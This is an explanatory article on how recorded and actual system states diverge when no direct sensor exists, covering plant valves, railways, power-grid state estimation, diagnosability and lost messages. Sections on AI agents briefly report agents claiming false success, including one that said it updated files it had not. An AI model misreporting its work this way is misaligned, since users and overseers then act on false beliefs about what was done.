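# Monitoring systems whose actions have no direct sensor: how recorded and actual state come apart

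## Actual, recorded and believed state

People who run power stations, railways and computer systems often have to judge whether equipment did what they told it to do when no instrument measures this directly. They rely instead on the order they sent, a temperature nearby, a log entry or a report from whoever did the job. This usually works, but when it fails, the operator acts on a false belief about the equipment's state. Safety engineers have spent decades learning how this happens, largely from accidents. The same problem now occurs with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

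Take a single valve in a chemical plant, and a lamp on the control panel with the label "closed". An operator presses a button, the control system sends the order to close, and the lamp comes on. But the lamp's wire runs from the order and not from the valve, so the lamp would come on just the same if the valve had jammed half open. (A lamp much like this one misled the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.)

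The *actual state* is the system's physical condition, such as a valve being half open. The *recorded state* is what a display, log, register or database shows, such as "closed" for that valve. The *believed state* is what the person or program in charge thinks is true. It often follows the record, but an operator who has seen the display give a wrong reading before may suspect that the valve is open even when the display shows "closed".

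In software, the actual and recorded states can be hard to tell apart. A flight reservation is an entry in the airline's database, so that entry is the actual state. A "refunded" entry in a shop's database is only a record, because the actual state is whether the money reached the customer.

The obvious remedy is to put a *direct sensor* on the valve, one that responds to the quantity of interest itself. *Position Indication Circuitry*, a nuclear training text, lists limit switches and reed switches for plain open-or-closed signals, and other devices that track the valve through its whole travel. Such sensors reduce mismatches between recorded and actual position but don't eliminate them. In a 1993 standard, the US Department of Energy (DOE) warned that faults in the sensor, the signal line or the display can make valve lamps wrong, and that some of these faults had gone unnoticed for a significant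 time. It advised verifying a valve's position at the valve, unless radiation or some other hazard rules that out. At the Susquehanna plant, however, the operating company had used control-room lamps for its periodic checks of emergency-cooling valves, according to *Standard Technical Specifications (BWR)* (1986), a guidance note from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

### Four substitutes for a sensor

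Where there is no direct sensor, or nobody consults it, people and programs fall back on four kinds of information.

| Substitute | Railway | Plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command indication: a sign that someone sent an order | The position of the signaller's lever, when the signal is out of sight | The lamp that lights on the order to close | A request for a refund in the agent's log |
| Indirect sign: a measurement of something else | The electrical effect of wheels on rails, from which a track circuit detects a train | A hot drain pipe below a valve that should be shut | A confirmation page after an online order |
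| Stored record | A register entry that a stretch of line is clear | A "shut" tag on a valve | A database row that reads "refunded" |
| The actor's own report | A track worker's call that everyone is off the line | A technician's word that a pump is isolated | A closing message that the refund is done |

A command indication is easy to provide because the control system already has the command. The NRC's guidelines for reviewing control rooms distinguish "demand" information, which shows the state that someone or something has commanded, from "status" information, which shows the state in effect. The guidelines call for status information wherever the operator's task requires it, and treat it as essential that a display identify which of the two it shows. Some current software shows both on one symbol. In AVEVA's *Valve Status by Color symbol component*, part of a commercial display library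 for plants, colours on the valve symbol indicate both the requested and the actual status, though the colour for actual status can be wrong if the signal behind it is wrong.

Indirect signs need interpretation. A hot drain pipe may mean that the valve is open now, or that it leaked an hour ago and the metal is still cooling. Indirect signs can also be faster but less accurate than other evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a public water supply in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Operators can measure leftover chlorine for a quick hint of possible contamination and use laboratory analysis of samples for a more accurate result later.

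A stored record may be correct when someone makes it and become wrong later. In 1991, an NRC inspector walking through Indian Point 3, a nuclear plant in New York State, noted that a boron injection valve was fully open, according to the indicator on its stem, although its tag listed it as shut. The tag was part of an operating order meant to protect the reactor coolant system. According to the account of the case, the valve had presumably been partly open a month earlier.

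The actor's own report comes from the party whose work is being checked. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, includes a user complaint about a job on 15 files. The user later found that the agent had not updated one of them. It had defined a function but never called it, and had reported otherwise. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch between an agent's claim of completion and the state of the system it worked on *false success*.

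Substitutes for a direct sensor can agree because they rely on the same observation. If a technician reports a valve shut, a clerk logs the report and a screen displays the log, the operator has three sources that all depend on the technician's observation. Similarly, a shift log copied from an indicator lamp adds no evidence beyond the lamp itself.

### Two errors

Someone can wrongly believe that an event happened or wrongly believe that it did not. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, names both errors in an agent's own report. An *overclaim* is a report of success after a failed attempt, and an *underclaim* is a report of failure after a successful one.

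The first error is serious because it ends the search for problems and lets the next step go ahead. Leveson's examples include the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* and the Mars Polar Lander. The ferry's captain thought the doors were closed and ordered the ship to leave its mooring. The lander's software registered a landing that had not taken place and shut down the descent engines.

The second error gets less attention but can also be fatal. It leads people to repeat an action that has already taken effect, or to withhold the one that should follow. Leveson mentions a real case in which an aircraft's computer had not registered the landing and overrode the pilots' attempts to brake.

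The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, out of the 202 the operator had requested. The machine often paused, and in the past this had caused only inconvenience, so she pressed the key to proceed. It stopped again and displayed the same message and dose.

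According to Leveson and Turner's reconstruction, the patient had received a massive overdose. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, and he died from complications five months afterwards. It is hard to see how the operator could have known. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The only explanation available for the message was the phrase "dose input 2", which a technician from the manufacturer later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. The number on the display suggested the dose was too low. The staff treated other patients on the machine for the rest of that day.

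An AI agent can make a milder version of the second error. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests embodied agents, which move about and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, usually because it kept navigating. It is unclear whether this amounts to a wrong belief, since failing to report success is different from reporting failure.

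A fixed rule for missing information still leaves some records wrong. Suppose a shop's software sends a refund and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the software treats the refund as failed and sends it again, some customers will be refunded twice, but if it treats the refund as complete, some will get nothing. Only checking the account reduces both kinds of error.

### Leveson's account of control

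Leveson's theory explains why the believed state matters. She uses "controller" for anything that steers a process, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a piece of software or a refinery manager. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process. This *process model* contains the current state of the system, the ways that state can change, and the relations that should hold between its variables. A thermostat's model contains little more than the room temperature and the setting, while an air traffic controller's is far larger. Software stores the model in program variables, and in people it is what psychologists call a mental model.

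The controller chooses its actions from its model of the process, which it can observe only through measurements. Feedback is supposed to keep the model consistent with the process. When the two differ, the controller may issue an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon. On this account, an accident can therefore happen even when every component is working.

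Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how a controller's model can come to differ from the process, and the valve example can illustrate each way. The model may be wrong from the start, as when a trainer teaches that the lamp shows the valve's position. Feedback may be missing or incorrect, as it is with the lamp. The controller may update the model wrongly after misreading a good gauge. There may also be a time lag, as when the valve takes half a minute to close and the operator checks after ten seconds. Leveson treats the failure of a correct command separately. The command may get lost, the actuator may be faulty, the power may be off, or an outside disturbance may interfere. The valve example combines a failed command with a wrong model. The jam alone would only need repair, but it becomes dangerous because the operator can't tell from the lamp that the valve is stuck.

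She cites a principle of system theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". But better measurement is not always enough. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal its hotspots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the start-up was going too slowly and added heat. But they also believed, as the designers did, that the ethylbenzene in the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. Because of this belief, the operators took the alarms and pressure swings for normal.

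Leveson claims that accidents, particularly those that arise from interactions between components, most often result from a mismatch between the actual state and what the controller believes it to be. She supports this with individual cases rather than a count, and almost any accident looks like a mismatch afterwards, when the investigator knows the actual state and the operator did not. She grants that explanations of why the contributing factors were present are often subjective, even when the physical facts are clear. The theory is most useful as a guide for investigators, who can ask what the controller believed and which measurement could have corrected that belief.

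### AI agents and their transcripts

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that issues a refund. The model produces text, and when that text is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds its response to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. The stored sequence of messages, calls and responses is the *transcript*. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has little information beyond the transcript, so the transcript is most of what Leveson calls the feedback channel.

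A transcript records an agent's calls and the replies to them, but not their effects on the world. Suppose it shows a call to refund £40, followed by the reply "accepted". The payment service may have put the request in a queue, where it fails an hour later. The call may have named the wrong order. Another program may reverse the payment overnight. In other cases, a refund may go through even though the reply is an error message. The call is a command indication, and the model's closing message is the actor's own report.

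Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the *outcome*, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday office tasks, 95.4% of the runs that did not pass involved missing, incomplete or misdirected changes to tools such as the calendar, notes or email, often after plausible intermediate work.

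Transcripts can hold better evidence than an "accepted" reply. If the agent looks up the order after the refund, the result is a fresh reading of the database and deserves more weight. An *end-state check* goes further by testing the world after the action without relying on the actor's report. Anthropic gives the example of a web-browsing test that checks whether an order exists in the underlying system, rather than relying only on the confirmation page.

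### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory can show what anyone could infer from a given set of measurements, such as whether two different states of a plant would produce identical readings. The result holds only as far as the theory's assumptions do, and it doesn't show how often such ambiguity arises.

Accident investigations provide the most detail about a single case, sometimes reconstructing minute by minute what the panel showed and how the crew interpreted it. They cannot establish how often indications are false, because no one investigates the occasions when the indicator was right. Maintenance and test records come closer to giving that rate, since technicians test valves and relays whether or not anything has gone wrong. The test dates also limit how long a false indication could have lasted. Experiments with people can isolate a cause by giving two groups the same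 fault and different displays, but the participants know that the fault poses no real danger.

Designers of AI agent benchmarks control the environment and can inspect its final state, so they can count both kinds of error. The resulting rates apply only to the tasks and models tested, and models change within months. Studies of agents in use cover real work, but those that depend on complaints miss every false success that no user has discovered. Testers of monitoring instruments carry out actions themselves and compare them with what the instrument captured. This can prove that an instrument misses something, but only among the actions the testers thought to try.

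## Theory: estimating quantities that have no sensor

People can sometimes calculate a quantity they can't measure from one they can. A water company can work out how much water left a reservoir overnight from the fall in its level. The company can't tell from this how much of that water reached customers and how much leaked from the pipes. Control theory has a test that shows in advance which quantities a set of readings can determine.

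### Kalman's observability test

The test comes from the engineer Rudolf Kalman's 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, which defines a system's state as the smallest set of numbers needed at one moment to predict its later behaviour. A system is *completely observable* if measurements over a finite period are enough to work out all of those numbers.

Take a tank with a gauge for the water level, h. Water enters at a known rate, u, and leaves through two outlets at constant rates, q1 and q2, which nobody measures. If the tank's floor covers one square metre, each litre adds a millimetre to the level. With h in millimetres and the flows in litres per minute,

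dh/dt = u − q1 − q2

The three unknowns are h, q1 and q2. The gauge measures h directly, which gives the first equation. The reading's rate of change gives a second once we subtract the known inflow, and any change in that rate gives a third. The test matrix shows how each equation depends on the unknowns.

| | h | q1 | q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate of change of the level, less the inflow | 0 | −1 | −1 |
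| Rate of change of the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *rank* of the matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. According to the textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability*, a system of this kind is observable if and only if the rank equals the number of unknowns. Here the rank is 2 and there are 3 unknowns, so the system is not observable. Taking further rates of change can't raise the rank, because they only produce combinations of the existing rows.

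Suppose the inflow is 10 litres a minute and the level falls by 2 mm a minute. The outflows must add up to 12 litres a minute, but they could be 7 and 5, or 12 and 0. The gauge would give the same readings in both cases for as long as anyone watched. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that a system that isn't observable has modes of behaviour that don't show up in the available outputs. If one outlet is leaking, even a more experienced operator with a more precise gauge couldn't tell which one from the level alone.

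A flow meter on either outlet would raise the rank to 3. The operator could also shut the first outlet for a few minutes and see how the level responds. If the flows are 7 and 5 litres a minute, the total drops from 12 to 5, which reveals both flows. But this relies on the valve shutting fully. If it sticks partway and still passes 3 litres a minute, the total drops only to 8, and the operator wrongly concludes that the outlets were carrying 4 and 8.

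The test assumes perfect readings and gives a yes-or-no result. A system can pass it even though its state is hard to estimate in practice, for instance when two states produce readings that differ by less than the gauge's error.

### Observers and the Kalman filter

The level and the total outflow are observable, so a program can estimate them. Kalman showed that the fastest way is to run an exact copy of the system's equations alongside the real system and correct the copy with the measured error. Engineers call such a program a *Luenberger observer*, after David Luenberger, who developed the idea in the 1960s.

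Suppose the program starts with a level of 500 mm, a known inflow of 10 litres a minute and an initial estimate that the total outflow is also 10. It predicts that the level will still be 500 mm after a minute, but the gauge reads 498. The reading minus the prediction, −2, is the *residual*. The program revises its outflow estimate to 12 and predicts 496 mm for the next minute, which is correct. It used two readings to find two unknowns, and Kalman proved that his scheme never needs more readings than there are unknowns.

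Such a fast correction works badly with a noisy gauge. If ripples shift a reading by 3 mm, this program changes its estimate of the outflow by 3 litres a minute, even though the outflow hasn't changed. A smaller correction would reduce the effect of ripples but take longer to detect a real leak.

The *Kalman filter* chooses the size of the correction from the expected errors. Suppose the prediction of the level has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 4 mm and the gauge has one of 3 mm. The filter moves its estimate from the prediction towards the reading by this fraction of the residual:

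4² ÷ (4² + 3²) = 0.64

If the prediction is 500 mm and the reading is 490 mm, the new estimate is 493.6 mm. Its typical error is 2.4 mm, smaller than that of the prediction or the gauge alone. The filter then predicts the next level. The uncertainty of the estimate grows a little because the flows may have changed, and the next reading reduces it again.

A filter also produces estimates of quantities that aren't observable. Suppose someone sets it up to estimate both outflows, with a first guess of 5 for each and equal uncertainty about both. When the readings show the total is 12, the filter raises both estimates to 6. The total is right, but the even split comes entirely from the first guess. The filter's calculated uncertainty about the split never shrinks, but an operator who sees only the two 6s can't know this.

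### Train odometry

A train's estimated position becomes less certain when corrections are far apart. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer on the train measures the distance travelled since the last *balise*, a beacon fixed between the rails at a known place. *A framework for GNSS-based solutions performance analysis in an ERTMS context* (Marais, Mayolle and colleagues, 2024) explains that wheel wear and sliding make the odometer's error grow with distance, and that balises reduce it. If a wheel is 1% smaller than the computer assumes, it turns more often per kilometre and the odometer over-reads by about 10 m each kilometre. These errors add up because they always have the same sign.

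The accuracy requirement is in *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), a part of the ETCS specification written by UNISIG, a group of signalling manufacturers. For a measured distance s, the error must be no more than 5 m + 5% of s in either direction, including the error in detecting the balise.

| Distance since the last balise group | Permitted error in either direction |
|---|---|
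| 0 m | 5 m |
| 100 m | 10 m |
| 1,100 m | 60 m |
| 2,000 m | 105 m |

When the train passes a balise group 2,000 m after the last one, the permitted error falls from 105 m to 5 m, then starts to grow again. The balise removes the accumulated error but does nothing about the worn wheel.

The table gives the limit that equipment must meet, and a good odometer may do much better. Still, the limit is loose for some purposes. Europe's Rail's *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025) specifies that a future positioning system should have an uncertainty of at most 60 m in either direction on the open line and 10 m at points and stopping places. An odometer that only just met the ETCS limit would exceed 60 m beyond 1,100 m from a balise, and 10 m beyond 100 m.

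The train's computer works with a *confidence interval*, a stretch of track that should contain the front of the train. A wide interval mainly causes delays, since points and level crossings that depend on the train's reported position stay locked or closed for longer. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *Localisation Performance Requirements from use cases* (2019) notes that on busy lines, equipment can meet the ETCS accuracy target and still not give satisfactory operation. The danger is greater when a train is outside its interval and nobody detects it. UNISIG therefore requires the equipment to calculate a safe interval even when it is malfunctioning, since a wide interval is then better than a narrow one in the wrong place.

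### A valve that sticks open

When the unknown has only two possible values, such as open and closed, Bayes' rule can do the updating. It starts from the chance that the valve is open before anyone looks, and adjusts this according to how likely the reading would be in each state:

P(open | reading) = P(reading | open) × P(open) ÷ P(reading)

Suppose a valve sticks open on 2% of the occasions when it should close. In a million attempts, it stays open 20,000 times. A lamp driven by the command shows "closed" all million times, so the chance that the valve is open when the lamp shows "closed" is still 2%.

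Now suppose each valve has a position switch that is wrong 1% of the time. The switches read "closed" for 200 of the 20,000 open valves and for 970,200 of the closed ones. A valve whose switch reads "closed" therefore has a 200 in 970,400 chance of being open, or about 0.02%.

An indirect sign falls somewhere between the lamp and the switch. Suppose the drain pipe below the valve is hot in 90% of cases when the valve is open, and in 30% of cases when it is closed, because of leftover heat. (These percentages, like the others here, are only for illustration.)

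| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the valve is open | Chance of seeing it if the valve is closed | Chance that the valve is open, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command lamp shows "closed" | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Drain pipe is cool | 10% | 70% | 0.3% |
| Drain pipe is hot | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| Switch shows "closed" | 1% | 99% | 0.02% |
| Switch shows "open" | 99% | 1% | 67% |

In the last row, the switch is right 99% of the time, but a third of its "open" readings are false alarms because closed valves are much more common than open ones. An operator who has seen several false alarms may start to ignore "open" readings, even though such a reading raises the chance that the valve is open from 2% to 67%.

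A second switch with the same error rate helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first switch's, because both would then read "closed" for only 2 of the 20,000 open valves. But suppose the switches share a bracket, and a loose bracket makes both wrong at once 0.1% of the time. If each switch is still wrong 1% of the time overall, both would read "closed" for about 22 open valves, roughly ten times as many.

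The result also depends on the 2% being right. That figure has to come from experience with similar valves, such as results from proof tests, in which technicians operate equipment to see whether it still works.

### Cross-checking the meters on a power grid

An electricity control room needs to know the voltage and phase angle at each point of the network, but many of its meters measure power flows instead. In 1970, Fred Schweppe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed estimating the whole state of a grid at once from more readings than strictly necessary. The spare readings allow the software to check the meters against one another. In its simplest form, the model is

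z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state, H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and e is the list of meter errors. The software finds the state that best fits the readings by minimising the sum of the squared residuals, giving more weight to the more accurate meters.

Suppose a substation has one incoming power line and two outgoing lines, each with an equally accurate meter. The true flows are 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 40 out. If the incoming meter wrongly reads 130, the readings no longer balance. The best fit is 120 in, and 70 and 50 out, which leaves a residual of 10 megawatts at every meter. The software can detect an error, but it can't identify the faulty meter because all three residuals are the same size.

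Suppose the first outgoing meter is also wrong and reads 90. The readings are now 130 megawatts in, and 90 and 40 out, which balance exactly. Every residual is zero, so the check no longer shows a fault, even though the estimate is still wrong by 30 megawatts on two of the lines.

Some meter errors can go undetected on any grid. Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi (2022), in *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data*, give the residuals as r = Se, where e is the vector of meter errors and the matrix S depends on the network and on the assumed accuracy of the meters. SH = 0, where H is the matrix that converts the grid's state x into the readings that error-free meters would give. If the meter errors equal Hc, where c is some change in the state, the readings are exactly what a grid in the state x + c would produce. Adding Hc to any existing errors leaves every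 residual unchanged, because S(e + Hc) = Se, so no test based on residuals can detect the addition.

Most faults don't match a possible state this closely, and control-room software can look for them in the residuals. It first compares the sum of squared residuals with a threshold (the *chi-square test*) to decide whether there is any bad data. If there is, it divides each residual by its expected size and picks the meter with the largest result, if that result exceeds 3. The software then drops that meter's reading, estimates the state again and repeats the process until the test finds no more bad data, as *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (2012) describes. When only one meter is faulty and other readings can check it, the largest result belongs to that meter.

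When two meters are faulty, the software can identify the wrong meter as faulty. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues give an example of a network with three connection points and six meters. Two meters at the third point are wrong by the same amount, so their readings still agree with each other. The largest normalised residual, 5.8, belongs to a correct meter on the line between points 2 and 3, so the standard procedure would discard that meter's reading first. The faulty meters have residuals of 5.6 and 2.8, and the second is low enough to pass the test.

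Their remedy is to recalculate the residuals with one reading left out at a time. When one of the two faulty meters is left out, the other gets the largest score. The method assumes that faulty meters interfere with each other only in pairs, which is reasonable for independent breakdowns but less so when many meters depend on the same communications link.

### What the theory takes for granted

Each of these methods needs a correct model and realistic figures for the size of the errors. According to D'Antona (2016), the usual method for power grids assumes that the network is known exactly, which is far from true.

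If the software assumes the wrong error sizes, it raises too many alarms or too few. If residuals are normally distributed, a good meter's residual exceeds the threshold of 3 in about one in 370 estimates. If all the meters are half as accurate as the software assumes, this rises to about 13% of estimates. If they are twice as accurate, there are almost no false alarms, but a fault must be twice as large to be flagged as it would with the correct error sizes.

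A missing component can be harder to notice. Suppose the tank has a crack that loses 2 litres a minute and isn't in the model. If the outlets have no meters, the observer will add the leak to its estimate of the total outflow. The residuals fall to zero, and the operator concludes that the outlets are carrying 12 litres a minute when they are carrying 10. If both outlets have meters, the level keeps falling 2 mm a minute faster than the measured flows explain. Residuals that always lie on one side of zero are a good sign that the model lacks something, since random errors would fall on both sides.

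A standard Kalman filter calculates its uncertainty from the model and the assumed error sizes, not from the readings, so the calculated uncertainty cannot show that the model is wrong. If an engineer models the outflow as constant, the filter makes smaller and smaller corrections as readings accumulate. When a leak starts after a month of steady operation, the outflow estimate may take a long time to respond, while its calculated uncertainty remains very low.

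The model of the sensor can also be wrong. The tank calculation assumes that the gauge reading changes with the water level at every height. This assumption fails if the water rises above the gauge's range, as liquid did in a tower at the Texas City refinery in 2005.

A computer can calculate where the rear of a train is from the train's length and the position of its front. But if a coupling breaks, some wagons stay behind while the calculated rear moves on, no matter how accurate the odometer is. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group therefore mentions combining the train's length with *integrity* information, which confirms that the train is still in one piece.

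For power grids, Zhu and Abur divide model errors into wrong parameters, such as the resistance of a line, and wrong *topology*, meaning which parts of the network are connected. Schweppe and Handschin (1974), in *Static state estimation in electric power systems*, had already traced topology errors to faulty information about switches and circuit breakers. Suppose a breaker has opened and disconnected a line, but the database still lists it as closed. The line's meter correctly reads zero, while the model predicts a flow of 40 megawatts. The residual test may then reject the meter's reading because it conflicts with the outdated record. *State estimation in power systems using linear model infinity* notes that the official report on the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada stressed the need for a robust state estimator.

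*Bad data analysis for power system state estimation* (Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues, 1975) also treats the structure of the network as a hypothesis that could be wrong. The procedure assumes which parts are connected, estimates the state, and then looks for errors. If the residuals are large, an engineer can repeat the estimate with the breaker assumed open and see whether it now agrees with the meter readings. This can reveal a wrong breaker record if the line has enough meters and someone thinks to try the alternative.

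## Theory: inferring unseen events and lost messages

Kalman's test applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as a water level. Operators often need to know instead whether an event happened, such as a valve sticking, a coupling breaking or a payment going through. Control engineers have a similar test for events, but when messages can get lost, some questions about them have no certain answer.

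### Diagnosability

A *discrete-event system* has distinct states, such as open and closed, and moves between them when events occur. Its log contains some events, such as commands, but not others, such as a valve sticking. An unseen fault is *diagnosable* if, within a limited number of events after the fault, the log always contains something that could not have appeared without it. Meera Sampath and colleagues introduced this idea in 1995, according to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026).

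In symbols, let s be any sequence of events that ends with the fault f, let t be the events that follow, and let P(st) be the part of the whole sequence that appears in the log. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, whenever t contains at least n events,

every possible sequence w with P(w) = P(st) contains f

Take a valve that a controller opens and closes in turn, and that can stick while it is open.

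| State | After "open" | After "close" | After an unseen "stick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open | | |
| Open | | Closed | Stuck open |
| Stuck open | Stuck open | Stuck open | |

If the log contains only the commands, it shows "open, close, open, close" whether or not the valve has stuck. Every sequence of events that includes the fault produces the same log as some sequence without it, so the fault is not diagnosable, no matter how long the log gets.

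If we add a flow sensor and there is always pressure behind the valve, the sensor reads "no flow" after a "close" command when the valve is healthy and "flow" when it is stuck open. No fault-free run can produce "flow" after "close", so the first "close" after the fault reveals it, and n = 1. But n is measured in events, not hours, so if the valve normally stays open for six months, the fault can go unnoticed for that long.

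If the controller could run forever without closing the valve, the fault would not be diagnosable under this definition. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) therefore uses a weaker definition, which requires detection only after an *indicator event*. For this fault, the indicator event is the command to close the valve.

Even then, a flow sensor may not be enough. One of their examples is a simple heating and cooling system with a pump, a valve, a pressure sensor on the pump and a flow sensor on the valve. The controller repeats the same four commands.

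| Command | Healthy valve | Valve stuck open | Valve stuck closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open valve | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow |
| Start pump | Pressure, flow | Pressure, flow | Pressure, **no flow** |
| Stop pump | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow |
| Close valve | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow | No pressure, no flow |

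As soon as the pump starts, the sensors detect a valve that is stuck closed, but they never detect one that is stuck open, because the pump runs only when the valve is supposed to be open.

Changing the order of the commands would fix this without another sensor. If the controller closed the valve just before stopping the pump, a stuck-open valve would show both pressure and flow, while a working one would show only pressure. Some pumps, however, can't run against a closed valve for long. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, warn that engineers often design the controller separately from the diagnostic system, and that this can significantly affect which faults are diagnosable. They propose designing the two together.

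To check larger systems, Sampath and colleagues build a program called a *diagnoser*. After each logged event, it lists every state the system could be in and labels each one normal or faulty. If every state on the list is labelled faulty, the fault must have happened. The fault is not diagnosable if the diagnoser can loop forever through lists that contain both labels, and both a healthy and a faulty system could produce that loop. The lists can become very long. Their model of a plant that cools nitric acid has only six components but 646 states. The time this check takes can grow exponentially with the size of the system, although later methods take only polynomial time, according to *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021).

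Sensors can fail too, and a model can include this by treating each sensor as another component. In the nitric acid model, a failed temperature sensor keeps reading on target, just as it would in a healthy plant. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) applies the definition of diagnosability to unreliable observations in general. Diagnosability is then harder to achieve because more histories fit the same log. If the flow sensor on the first valve could miss the flow any number of times in a row, no finite n would be enough.

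If a single monitor can always infer that a fault has happened, it can also infer when none has. But when the log is split between several monitors, either ability can exist without the other, according to *Runtime Verification*. The monitors could share their parts of the log, but this works only if their messages arrive.

### The two generals problem

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together and lose if only one of them does. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general sends the message "attack at dawn", but he won't attack until he knows it has arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but she won't attack until she knows that it has arrived too. If the first general replies that he received it, he is again unsure whether his message arrived.

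No finite exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack if any message can be lost. Suppose one could, and consider the shortest such exchange. The general who sends the last message gets no reply, so she must attack whether or not it arrives. The other general must then also attack whether or not it arrives, or the sender might attack alone. The exchange therefore works without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest. The argument fails only for an exchange with no messages, in which the generals fixed the time before they separated.

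More messengers make a failed attack less likely but not impossible. A shop that asks a payment service for a refund has an easier problem, since the two don't have to act at the same moment. The shop only needs to find out whether the refund happened, and any reply settles that. If no reply comes, the shop still doesn't know, and the payment service can't tell whether its last reply arrived.

### What a timeout means

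Suppose the shop's software sends 10,000 refund requests to the payment service, and the network loses 1% of messages in each direction. Then 100 requests never arrive. The payment service receives the other 9,900, makes the refunds and replies, but the network loses 99 of those replies.

| What happened | Number | Refund made? | What the shop's software receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network lost the request | 100 | No | Nothing |
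| Network lost the reply | 99 | Yes | Nothing |
| Both messages arrived | 9,801 | Yes | A reply |

The software gives up waiting for a reply 199 times. In 99 of those cases, the customer already has the money. If the software resends all 199 requests and the service can't recognise repeats, about 98 customers will get two refunds. If it treats all 199 as complete, 100 customers will get nothing.

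The share of timeouts in which the refund was made depends on where messages are lost. If the network lost 0.1% of requests and 1% of replies, the refund would have been made in about 91% of timeouts. A slow service has the same effect as a lost reply, since it may make the refund after the software has stopped waiting. AI agents also can't tell from a timeout alone whether a tool call was carried out.

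Silence after repeated attempts is harder to interpret. Suppose the software tries each refund up to three times, and the service ignores repeats of a refund it has already made. If the losses are independent, about 8 refunds in a million get no reply to any of the three attempts. The refund is missing only if the network lost all three requests, which happens once in a million, so about 87% of the refunds that get no reply were made. In practice, three failures in a row are more likely to mean that the connection or the service is down, and then the refund may well not have happened.

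### Repeats, readings and comparisons

One remedy is to make repeats harmless. Some commands, such as "set the valve to closed", are already safe to repeat, but "turn the valve by another quarter" is not. For a refund, the shop's software can attach a unique key to the request and reuse that key for every retry. The payment service stores each key with its result, and if a key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again.

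Keys prevent duplicates, but the shop still doesn't know the outcome until a reply arrives. The method also fails if the software crashes, loses the key and creates a new one, or if the service deletes old keys before the last retry. The service also has to store the key and make the payment as a single step. If the payment goes through a separate bank, the service can crash between storing the key and making the payment, and then, like the shop, it can't tell whether the payment went through.

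The software can also read back the state by looking up the refund. If the lookup is lost, the software can safely repeat it. Finding the refund usually settles the matter. If the lookup finds none, the original request may just be delayed and the refund may appear a minute later, or the lookup may have read a copy of the database that is a few seconds out of date. For a physical action such as closing a valve, reading back the state requires a sensor or a person at the valve.

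A third approach is to compare the intended and actual states at regular intervals. Each night, for example, the shop could check its list of approved refunds against the bank's list of payments and correct the differences. This catches errors whatever their cause, including ones that produced no timeout. But mistakes can last until the next comparison, and by then some can't be undone. Requests still in progress also look like errors, and if the list of approved refunds is itself wrong, correcting the payments to match it will make them wrong too.

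### Trains that report their own position

Railway engineers have had to combine several of these ideas in one design. Under ETCS, a train can report its position and whether it is complete by radio. The specifications have always included a version that separates trains using only these reports. This version needs no detection equipment on the track, so it is cheaper, and it can let trains run closer together.

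A train that loses its radio connection or is switched off stops reporting its position but may still move. A control system that relied only on these reports would have no record of any train after a restart. The EEIG ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (2026) describes a compromise, called Hybrid Level 3 until 2022. The railway keeps a limited number of physical detectors, such as track circuits or axle counters, and the control system divides each long physical section into shorter virtual ones. Each virtual section is in one of four states.

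| State | Position report from a train there? | What the control system has established |
|---|---|---|
| Free | No | There is no train in the section |
| Occupied | Yes | The train is complete and nothing is close behind it |
| Ambiguous | Yes | Another vehicle may be close behind the train |
| Unknown | No | There may or may not be a vehicle in the section |

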